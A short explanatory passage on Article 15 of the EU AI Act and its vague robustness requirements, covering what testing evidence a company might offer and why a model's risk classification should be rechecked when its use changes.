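Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a level of attacker knowledge or an acceptable success rate. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and want future standards to draw more on machine-learning research. Until such standards exist, a company has to justify its own choices. Test results for each plausible leak, a white-box test and a written plan for responding to a theft would be reasonable evidence, although none guarantees compliance.

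A filter for product photographs probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but the same model might fall within them if another firm adapted it to screen job applicants or control a machine. The owner should therefore recheck the classification whenever the use changes.
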